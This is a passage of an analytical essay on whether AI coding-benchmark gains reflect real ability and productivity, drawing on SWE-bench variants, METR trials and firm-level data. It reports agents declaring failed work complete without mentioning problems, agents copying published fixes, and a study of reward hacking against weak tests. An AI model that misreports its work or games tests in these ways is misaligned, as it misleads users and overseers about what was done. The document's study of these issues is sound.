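The seven models came from different teams with different training data, so Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models themselves. They trained on each of the three Django tasks separately, with 3,180 examples per task, and kept related classes in the same split so that no test method had a closely related method in the training set.

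Each of the six resulting models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained for. On the other tasks, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. For example, training the 32B model to finish methods raised its score on that task by 14.5 points but lowered its repair score by 22.8.

The experiment controls for the code, the starting model and the training method, so it is good evidence that small-scale fine-tuning on one task produces a specialised model. It is much weaker evidence about the models that large AI companies train, because Shibaev and colleagues used a standard recipe without trying to optimise it, on models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers used large-scale reinforcement learning, was also the only model to improve on most of the other tasks, though it started from a newer Qwen model and most of its changes were tiny.

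### Frontier models improve on many tests at once

Shibaev and colleagues also gave their Django tasks to eight commercial models to check that the tasks were solvable. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points at writing methods, 13 at finishing them and 18 at repairing them. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3 points at writing methods and 27 at finishing them, but scored 7 points lower at repairing them. These models have become better at more than resolving issues, although they may have memorized some of the missing methods, since Django's code is public.

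Results like these are the usual argument for a general coding ability, which Shibaev and colleagues define as a hidden factor that makes a model's scores on different programming tasks rise and fall together. Among the eight commercial models, scores on the three Django tasks correlate positively with one another (0.61, 0.50 and 0.37), but eight models are too few to measure these correlations well.

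Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to a wide range of benchmarks, including many that have nothing to do with code. It assigns each model a single ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

One number per model can summarise dozens of tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. That is evidence against the idea that companies have been training for one coding benchmark and neglecting everything else. It doesn't show that the shared factor is ability. Suppose that a model's score on any public benchmark is

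score = ability + familiarity + noise

where familiarity is whatever the model gains from having seen public tests and material like them. If the three parts are independent and the noise is separate for each benchmark, then the correlation between two public benchmarks is

(var(ability) + var(familiarity)) / (var(ability) + var(familiarity) + var(noise))

The variances of ability and familiarity affect the correlation only through their sum. If the variances are 9 for ability, 0 for familiarity and 1 for noise, the correlation is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if they are 1, 8 and 1, although the scores then reflect mostly familiarity. Adding more public benchmarks wouldn't help separate the two.

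Scores on a test of unseen tasks can distinguish the two cases, because familiarity doesn't raise them. Their correlation with scores on a public benchmark would be 0.9 in the first case and 1/√(10 × 2), or about 0.22, in the second. In practice, newer models probably have more of both ability and familiarity, which would keep even this correlation high. Comparing how many points models gain on each kind of test is therefore safer.

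### Recent issues

Issues that are newer than the model can serve as unseen tasks. SWE-rebench collects fresh issues and their fixes from GitHub every month, runs most models five times in the same scaffold, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any tasks are older than the model's release. SWE-bench-Live also adds issues as they appear.

For February 2026, SWE-rebench used 57 problems from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 with 62.8%. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was about 81%, and memorization of its problems is a possible explanation for the 16-point difference.

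But the same model's score on fresh issues can change by nearly that much in a month. According to AI-Radar, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on January's 48 tasks and 13.6 points more in February, while GLM-5 rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. Between the two rounds, SWE-rebench changed the issues, removed an 80-step limit and began naming, in some of the larger tasks, the functions that the tests call. These changes are unrelated to how much the models had seen before, so difficulty and test conditions alone could easily produce a 16-point gap between two benchmarks.

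The order of the models is only a little more informative. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* lists six models whose makers reported Verified scores within 3 points of one another. On SWE-rebench, the same six range from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some of the Verified scores may owe more to familiarity with the tasks than others, but the makers used their own scaffolds, which could also explain the difference. SWE-rebench's sample of 57 tasks is also small, and its margins of error of 0.5 to 3 points cover only the variation between runs. The choice of tasks adds a standard deviation of about 6.5 points to a score of 60%, though some of that variation affects all models alike.

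OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so it might have trained on February's issues. It scored 62.8%, slightly below GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In this one comparison, a few weeks of possible exposure to the issues evidently didn't help much.

SWE-rebench can't easily show how much models have improved over a long period, because its tasks keep changing. Later results reported by the technology site TheWinCentral show progress that the average score hides. GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five of its runs, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4, but the two models solved about the same number at least once. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Opus 4.6 and about as many as Opus 4.7.

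### Private code

Tasks from private code make a better audit measure because they can stay the same as new models arrive. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from 18 private startup codebases. Outsiders can't look up the fixes, and a model is unlikely to have trained on them.

Most of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4's public and private scores on the leaderboards that Deng and colleagues maintain comes from differences in run limits. The model scores 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, but the public run allowed 250 turns with no spending limit. With 50 turns and a limit of $2 per task, it scored 17.6% on the public tasks. Deng and colleagues compare the private scores with these limited runs.

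The next table uses the limited runs for the 2025 models. The 2026 models ran in a newer scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on both sets.

| Models compared | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | 25.9% → 59.1% (+33.2) | 15.7% → 43.4% (+27.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.6 | 22.7% → 51.9% (+29.2) | 17.8% → 47.1% (+29.3) |
| Best model, 2025 → 2026 | 25.9% → 61.5% (+35.6) | 17.8% → 51.5% (+33.7) |

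The private scores rose almost as much as the public ones. If memorised fixes or web searches had driven the public gains, the private scores should have lagged well behind. Some of the improvement must come from the new scaffold and looser limits, but those would help on both sets. The similar rise is the best evidence so far that frontier models' gains up to mid-2026 were mostly real.

The comparison between private and public tasks doesn't rule out a moderate distortion. Each gain on the private tasks is uncertain by 7 or 8 points, and OpenAI's models gained 5.5 points less on those tasks than on the public ones. Using private code also doesn't stop an agent from finding the fix in the repository's history if the test environment includes that history.

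The lower private scores are harder to interpret. The startups' code may be more difficult, as Deng and colleagues believe. In a separate test, they showed how much difficulty can change a score when exposure stays the same. When they removed only the list of requirements and the function names from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of that drop came from correct solutions that failed because they used the wrong names.

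Across the ten models with comparable results, public and private scores have a correlation of 0.99, because both rose so much between 2025 and 2026. Among the four 2026 models, the correlation is only 0.36. GPT-5.4 ranks second of the four on the public tasks and last on the private ones, where it is only 8 points behind the leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. With so few models and margins of error of about 6 points, the private scores can't reliably rank models this close together.

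As of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were not on either leaderboard, so the private scores provide no evidence about the last part of the rise on Pro, from about 60% to 80% and then to 99% on the repaired version. Scale AI's held-out tasks could show whether developers have been tuning their models to the public ones, but Deng and colleagues keep them for internal analysis and don't plan to add the results to the public leaderboards.

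### Projects that build on the agent's own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep working on code it wrote itself, which issue-resolution benchmarks leave out. Each of its 69 tasks is a project of 5 to 15 steps. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it to each later version up to 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left behind, and has a budget of two to four hours and its own hidden tests. Most steps also test that earlier features still work. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

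| Model | Steps passed | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% |

All nine models failed 38 of the tasks in all four attempts, although Claude Opus 5.5 had solved at least 93% of Verified's tasks in Liu and Han's offline test. The difference is that the work is far bigger. The reference solution for the first step of the PHP task has about 37,000 lines, compared with an average of 107 for a whole task in SWE-Bench Pro. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because the projects are well-known public ones, such as PHP, Redis and PostgreSQL, and the models have surely trained on much of their code.

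The scoring rule also lowers the scores. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete an eight-step task 0.568⁸, or about 1%, of the time. It solves 18.5% of tasks because its successes cluster in certain tasks. Across all models, agents passed 70% of the steps that came right after a pass and 14% of those that came right after a failure.

That difference could mean that agents get stuck in their own bad code, but it could equally mean that some projects are hard from beginning to end. In a task about the Ethereum blockchain, 15 of 36 attempts passed the first step and only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, but those last steps also add difficult cryptography. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to start each step from a correct solution to separate the two effects, which they haven't done yet.

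Their records do show a weakness that matters outside benchmarks. Agents seldom ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem, often after testing its code only against its own understanding of the requirements. In one attempt to build a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests, then failed because the hidden tests included 22 for floating elements, compared with 2 in the public set. Successful runs more often used an independent check, such as an official test suite that the agent had found and built itself.

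The models rank in the same order as on SWE-Bench Pro V2, as far as the two can be compared. Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both, by 2 points on V2 and by 11 here, although the confidence intervals for the larger gap overlap slightly and each model ran in its own company's scaffold. Zeng and colleagues tested only models from 2026, so their results can't show whether models have improved as fast on long projects as on issue resolution.

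### Where the gains are narrow

The evidence of narrow gains is convincing for small open models fine-tuned on issue resolution and little else. A higher SWE-bench score for such a model is a reason to expect better issue resolution, and probably better use of a scaffold, but not better code in general. If the target is general coding ability, this fits the definition of a Goodhart effect fairly well, because developers trained the models for this kind of task and the models improved little at other coding work as their scores rose.

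Frontier models up to about mid-2026 improved on private code about as much as on public tasks, which suggests that their gains extend beyond the public tasks. This doesn't show that training on issue resolution caused the broader improvement, because developers train these models on many kinds of work at once. To find out what the issue-resolution training contributed, an outsider would need two versions of the same model, one with that training and one without.

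## Whether engineering output has risen with the scores

An agent can be very good at fixing issues without helping a company finish more software. Researchers have mainly looked for an effect on output by timing developers on individual tasks and tracking the work of whole firms.

### METR's trials with open-source developers

In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and found that tasks took 19% longer with it. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9% at about the same time, so the trial gave good reason to doubt that high scores meant useful tools. But it tested the tools of early 2025, and its result is now out of date.

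A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

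Both newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks that AI probably saved time and that the trial missed much of the gain because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

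Holding back one such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of this kind, the trial underestimated the benefit. But even the developer with the largest estimated gain was only 25% faster.

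The timings have other problems. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and provide very weak evidence of the size of the gains.

### Code and finished work at 718 firms

A developer who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily make the firm more productive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) looks at firms directly, using records from Jellyfish, a platform companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

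The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. For example, if the number of issues resolved each month rises from 100 to 110 at a firm that starts using agents, and from 100 to 106 at a similar firm without them, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 4 issues a month. This works only if both numbers would have risen equally without agents. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible because adoption dates depend heavily on how long legal and security approval takes.

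They estimated separate effects for agents and for assistants, simpler tools that suggest code while an engineer works.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished work | small rise (not significant) | small rise (not significant); more than 12% ruled out |

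Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use, and an "epic" once a whole project or feature is complete. If firms had started taking on bigger issues, the count would understate their progress, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

If coding gets faster, a firm could also employ fewer engineers and keep its output flat. Chen and Stratton found no significant drop in the number of engineers. But they could rule out only a drop of more than 13.8%, so some firms may have done this.

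They attribute the missing output mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests stayed the same size. That suggests reviewers objected to the quality of the code. Stricter approval rules after outages may explain part of the increase.

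All of these effects probably look smaller than they are because only some engineers use agents. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and write 60% more code, the firm as a whole writes 30% more. But partial use shrinks the effect on finished work in the same proportion, so it can't explain why code increased so much more than finished work did.

The figures released in August end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the strongest agents. In November, Chen and Stratton extended the data to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sees the extended data as further support for the view that teams now write code faster than they can read it.

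### How a large gain in coding becomes a small gain in output

Even without any trouble in review, faster coding speeds up only part of an engineer's work. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the work on a feature and AI makes it three times as fast. As a share of the original time, the feature then takes

0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 3 = 0.80

That is a saving of 20%, which lets the same team finish 25% more features, because 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. Further increases in coding speed add less and less:

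| Coding speed | Time per feature | Features finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 85% | +18% |
| 3 times | 80% | +25% |
| 10 times | 73% | +37% |
| Instant | 70% | +43% |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a similar calculation of how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. Even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would raise this team's output by less than half.

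The gain is smaller if faster coding creates work for other people. Suppose a feature takes 12 hours of coding, 8 hours of review and 20 hours of everything else. Tripling the coding speed cuts the total from 40 hours to 32. If the new code needs 12 hours of review instead of 8, the total is 36 hours, and at 16 hours of review it is back to 40.

Delays are worse when only a few people can approve changes. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer, interviewed for the study, on a project where one senior engineer had to approve every change. The senior engineer could review the junior's work only about once a week. If the junior wrote changes twice as fast, most of the extra ones would wait for review.

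But Amdahl's law doesn't explain why code per resolved issue rose in Chen and Stratton's data. Code rose by 30% and resolved issues by at most 12%, so code per resolved issue rose by at least about 16% (1.30 ÷ 1.12 = 1.16). Some of the extra code was probably rework after review, and some may have been waiting for approval or part of longer solutions to the same problems.

### What a better model adds

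Comparing people who use different AI models shows more directly whether a higher score makes a practical difference. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

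Because everyone got the same task, people couldn't hold back work they would rather do with AI, a problem that had spoiled METR's previous trial. Few people had a reason to refuse, since both groups had AI. But the pilot can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, much like a benchmark, and nobody had to approve the code. The figure of 1.8 refers to how long people worked, not to how fast the Fable 5 group's scripts ran.

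On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users in Claude Code had to go back to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied how the switch affected their work, and Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work, while starting to use an agent had a much larger effect.

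On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, Fable 5 had scored about 30% and Opus 4.8 about 13%, so a large gap in benchmark scores apparently had little effect on how much code developers merged. This is some of the best evidence for the critics. But a couple of weeks is a short time, and some of the changes merged then were probably under way before the shutdown. Developers may also have used Fable 5 for harder problems, which a count of merged changes wouldn't show.

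The two results are compatible if reviewers limit how much code gets merged. METR's participants could use every improvement immediately, while Hua's developers presumably needed other people's approval. The studies also differ in their tasks and in the older model they used, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Faster research at Anthropic

An AI company is an unusually good place to look for gains because its engineers use agents heavily and get new models before anyone else. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Better models are the main product of Anthropic's engineering and research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how fast those models are improving.

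METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

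Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. There is also a problem with using the result to defend benchmarks, since METR measured the acceleration with benchmark scores. If "inflation" is the number of points a score rises for each point of real progress, then

measured speed-up = real speed-up × (inflation now ÷ inflation before)

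Steady inflation cancels out of the measured speed-up, but growing inflation, which a Goodhart effect would produce, would exaggerate it. For example, if inflation had grown from 1.2 to 1.5, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would correspond to a real one of about 1.5.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR leaves open two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

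Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument is Amdahl's law in reverse. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

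(3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the required speed-up at 4 to 9 times initially, and perhaps 10 times today, because good ideas get harder to find. That is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees informally report.

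These numbers depend heavily on the assumed equal weights. Still, output could only double even with very large gains in individual productivity, so it is risky to infer from a modest rise in output that agents aren't much use.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company that trains models may also be able to use faster coding more easily than a bank or a hospital can.

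### Work that is hard to grade

METR has also been testing models on longer and less well-defined work. It rates tasks by how long they take people, and in its earlier tests the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

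Models can now do most of the tasks that METR has timed people doing, which is part of the difficulty. The new tasks are much longer, and METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person. Others have no automatic test, so people have to judge the results.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. On test design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar".

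OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, attempted real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The benchmark scores could still be accurate, because a model can be excellent at repairing bugs and poor at deciding which tests are worth building. But these results suggest why an organisation might gain less from agents than it would expect from the scores, since people still have to do the work that agents do badly. The task sets are small and the graders may disagree about what is useful, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at that work.

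### When output becomes the target

Measures of output can mislead in the same way as benchmarks. Engineers can make more commits by saving the same work in smaller pieces, and merge more changes by splitting one pull request into three. A team can resolve more issues by writing smaller ones. Chen and Stratton's check on the predicted length of issues would probably detect the smaller issues, but most companies don't have such a check.

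Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa accounts for coding being only part of research, but assumes that new lines of code are worth as much as old ones and that the code has not become wordier. Otherwise, the estimate could be too high even if nobody deliberately inflated the amount of code.

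Wordier code alone could account for much of the eightfold rise. If Anthropic's agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as a person would for the same task, as the median model did in Goel and colleagues' study, eight times as much code would amount to about 3.4 times as much work done. Most of the extra edits in that study were tests, which may be worth having but aren't extra features. Anthropic also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

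Bugs can also raise the count of merged changes. If an agent's change contains a mistake and the agent later fixes it, the company has merged two changes to get one working result. The study of 6,774 pull requests found that merged agent-written changes need later fixes more often than human-written ones.

A survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Speed is how much faster people complete their tasks, while value is what they, their team or their managers would find worthwhile. Someone who uses an agent to produce ten reports that nobody needed has become much faster without creating much value. But the answers are people's own estimates, and METR's first trial had shown such estimates to be quite unreliable.

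### Four explanations for a lag

Engineering output has probably risen, but at most firms it has risen much less than benchmark scores. There are at least four possible reasons, and more than one may apply.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Agents save little time even on small, well-described bugs | Mostly against, up to mid-2026: scores on private code rose almost as much as public ones |
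| Work the benchmark never covered | Agents save time on such bugs but not on design or other open-ended work | For: models do worse on METR's judgment tasks and on real work at Epoch AI |
| Bottlenecks elsewhere | Much more code and longer reviews, with little more finished work | For: Chen and Stratton found this at 718 firms |
| Slow adoption | Engineers who use agents finish more, and a firm's output rises as more of them do | Mixed: take-up is uneven within firms, but many open-source developers already refuse to work without AI |

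Only inflated scores would mean that the benchmark exaggerates how well agents fix issues, but the explanations overlap. Reviews may be a bottleneck because the agents' code is poor in ways that the hidden tests don't check. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed those tests. If poor code is the cause, improving it would help more than hiring reviewers. If the code is good and there is just too much of it, more reviewers should raise output quickly.

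Slow adoption should be the easiest explanation to test, since firms have records of who uses which tools. If it is the main cause, teams in which everyone uses agents should already be finishing much more work than comparable teams in which few people do. Comparing heavy and light users would be misleading, because the keenest users may have been more productive to begin with. Introducing the tools to teams in a random order would be a better test.

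A larger experiment could separate the other explanations. A company could randomly give some teams a stronger model, some extra reviewers, some both, and some neither. It would record finished work separately for small bugs and larger projects, and count later repairs against it. If the stronger model helped only teams with extra reviewers, a lack of reviewers would be limiting output. If it helped with small bugs but not larger projects, even with enough reviewers, the benchmark would be leaving out the work that matters most. If it didn't help even with small bugs, in teams that had plenty of reviewers and used the model every day, its higher score would be hard to defend as evidence of greater engineering ability.

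## The argument from analogy, premise by premise

Critics who compare SWE-bench with school tests or car emissions seldom write their argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The resolution rate is a proxy for engineering ability.
2. The proxy became a target, with money and reputation attached.
3. It rose more than the ability it stands for.
4. Pressure to raise it caused the excess, through mechanisms known from other fields.
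5. So people should discount gains in the score, as they would discount inflated school scores.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that an argument from analogy starts from accepted similarities between two systems and infers a further similarity. Such an argument can make its conclusion more probable but can't prove it.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal relations, which are likenesses between two domains, and vertical relations, which link properties within one domain. Published scores and high stakes are horizontal likenesses between coding benchmarks and Chicago's schools, but Kaggle's competitions share them too, and Kaggle's scores mostly held up. Chicago had a vertical link that Kaggle lacked, because teachers who feared sanctions could change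 the answer sheets before anyone else saw them. So premise 4 matters most, and direct evidence about coding agents should count for more than any resemblance to schools.

### Is the score only a proxy?

Companies buy coding agents to help with their own code, not to repair the 2019 version of Django, so a resolution rate is at best a sign that an agent can give that help. The hidden tests also miss much of what maintainers care about, since METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

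However, the score is close to a direct measurement of a narrower ability, which is fixing small, well-described Python bugs. Giving an agent 500 such bugs is a reasonable way to find out how often it can fix them, much as a typing test measures typing.

The premise is true for both targets, but critics sometimes switch between them. They point out that the benchmark leaves out design and code review, which matters for the broad target, and then treat the omission as evidence that bug-fixing scores are inflated. The benchmark has always left those things out, so their absence isn't evidence of inflation. The argument needs one target throughout. The fairest choice is the ability to resolve ordinary issues, including ones the agent has never seen, because that is what the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

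### Did it become a target?

Companies wanted high scores. Martinez and Franch linked 76 entries on the Lite and Verified leaderboards to publicly available products. On Verified, those entries had a median score of 55.8%, compared with 39.6% for non-commercial ones. In February 2025, the software firm Sonar bought AutoCodeRover, a university spin-off that had competed on both leaderboards, though not necessarily because of its scores. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, technology executives also tell shareholders their companies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college subjects.

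The best objection is that nobody can check whether cheating on SWE-bench rose with the stakes. Jacob and Levitt could do this for Chicago because they had several years of data from before the 1996 reforms. SWE-bench had only a few months without much commercial pressure, and the agents tested in that period were weak. The first leaderboard entries came from universities and scored at most about 20%, and other organizations started to join in May and June 2024.

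Pressure also works differently on a model than on an employee who could lose a job. It affects the model only through its developers' decisions about what to train it on, what behavior to reward and which version to release. The premise is still true and is the easiest of the five to accept.

### Did it rise more than ability?

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, treats the drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to the newer SWE-bench Pro as a measure of inflation. Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% and 69.2%.

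But Scale AI designed Pro to be harder, and a harder exam lowers marks even if nobody has prepared for the easier one. Changes in scores are more informative than the scores themselves. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the score rose 6.4 points on Verified and 10.8 on Pro. If Verified had exaggerated progress, it should have shown the larger gain. This is weak evidence against exaggeration, though, because few Verified tasks were left to solve and companies were also competing on Pro.

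A more sophisticated version of the case uses the tasks with weak tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to fool the tests of 49 Verified tasks. For 28 of them, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the human fix. Across 134 leaderboard entries, agents' pass rate on those 28 tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty.

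Most of this apparent undeserved credit comes from the makeup of the comparison group. Attacks also fail on tasks with impossible tests, so that group contained most of the tasks that hardly any agent could pass. When Rajan compared the 28 tasks only with others that the attacking model could pass, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pooling three rounds of attacks still left a modest effect, which chance alone would produce about 1.4% of the time. Weak tests probably do add to scores, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

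The premise is true of only some scores. It holds for small open models fine-tuned on issue resolution, if the target is coding in general. It also holds for some mid-2026 scores on Pro, where blocking access to the published fixes turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Most of the evidence is against the premise for the long rise in Verified scores up to 2025. Stricter tests reject a fairly constant share of passes, and scores on tasks a model probably hadn't seen rose about as fast as scores on other tasks. Nobody has published scores on private code that could settle the question for the latest gains, to 96% on Verified and 99% on the repaired Pro.

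### Did pressure cause the excess?

*SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks with some visible tests and grades them on hidden tests. Agents often did much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, especially when the tasks were long, and *SpecBench* presents this gap as an example of Goodhart's law.

The gap is real and matters to anyone who relies on an agent's own tests. But a longer task has more features that can interact badly, so a fixed set of visible tests covers less of it. The added length doesn't put more pressure on the agent, and an honest programmer would probably show a gap that grows with length too. A better test for a Goodhart effect would be to give the same tasks to two versions of an agent, only one of which had been rewarded for passing visible tests.

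Copied fixes are a better candidate, since the rate of copying rose steeply over several model generations. However, it then fell from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues counted only tasks that a model had passed, and a model that stops copying may fail the task, so their method could exaggerate the drop. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Companies presumably cared as much about their scores after the drop as before it, so the stakes alone don't determine how much agents copy. Differences in network access between the runs may also have contributed to the drop.

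The main objection from an older benchmark is that Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of competition had distorted ImageNet scores. But nobody found an easy shortcut on ImageNet, and SWE-bench has one because the fixes are on the internet.

Pressure is therefore a plausible cause of the copying, although nobody has separated its effect from that of agents getting better at finding things. It is a much less plausible cause of weak tests, which came with the original projects, or of remembered fixes, which a developer can include in training data by accident.

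### Does a school-style discount follow?

Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't establish how much to discount benchmark gains. In Texas, the gain on the federal reading test was only about a third of the gain on the state's own test. Applying the same discount to SWE-Bench Pro would reduce the 35.6-point rise in the best public-task score between the 2025 and 2026 models to about 12 points. But the best score on private startup code rose by 33.7 points, with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the discount would have removed most of a gain that was largely real.

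The size of the discount depends on the example chosen. Fourth-grade maths in Texas suggests a much smaller one, and ImageNet suggests none. The analogy is therefore a good reason to ask for an audit before believing a large gain, but it is a poor substitute for the audit itself. Where no audit exists, it is sensible to be less certain about the gain without subtracting an amount borrowed from another field.

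### What makes software easier to check

Because an agent's patch is text, anyone can test it again years later, whereas a past class of students can't retake its exams. Liu and colleagues analyzed 254 leaderboard entries from their saved results without running any models, and Yu and colleagues ran stricter tests on more than 11,000 saved patches that had passed. To study one school district, Koretz and colleagues needed 840 children, as well as officials who were willing to risk embarrassment.

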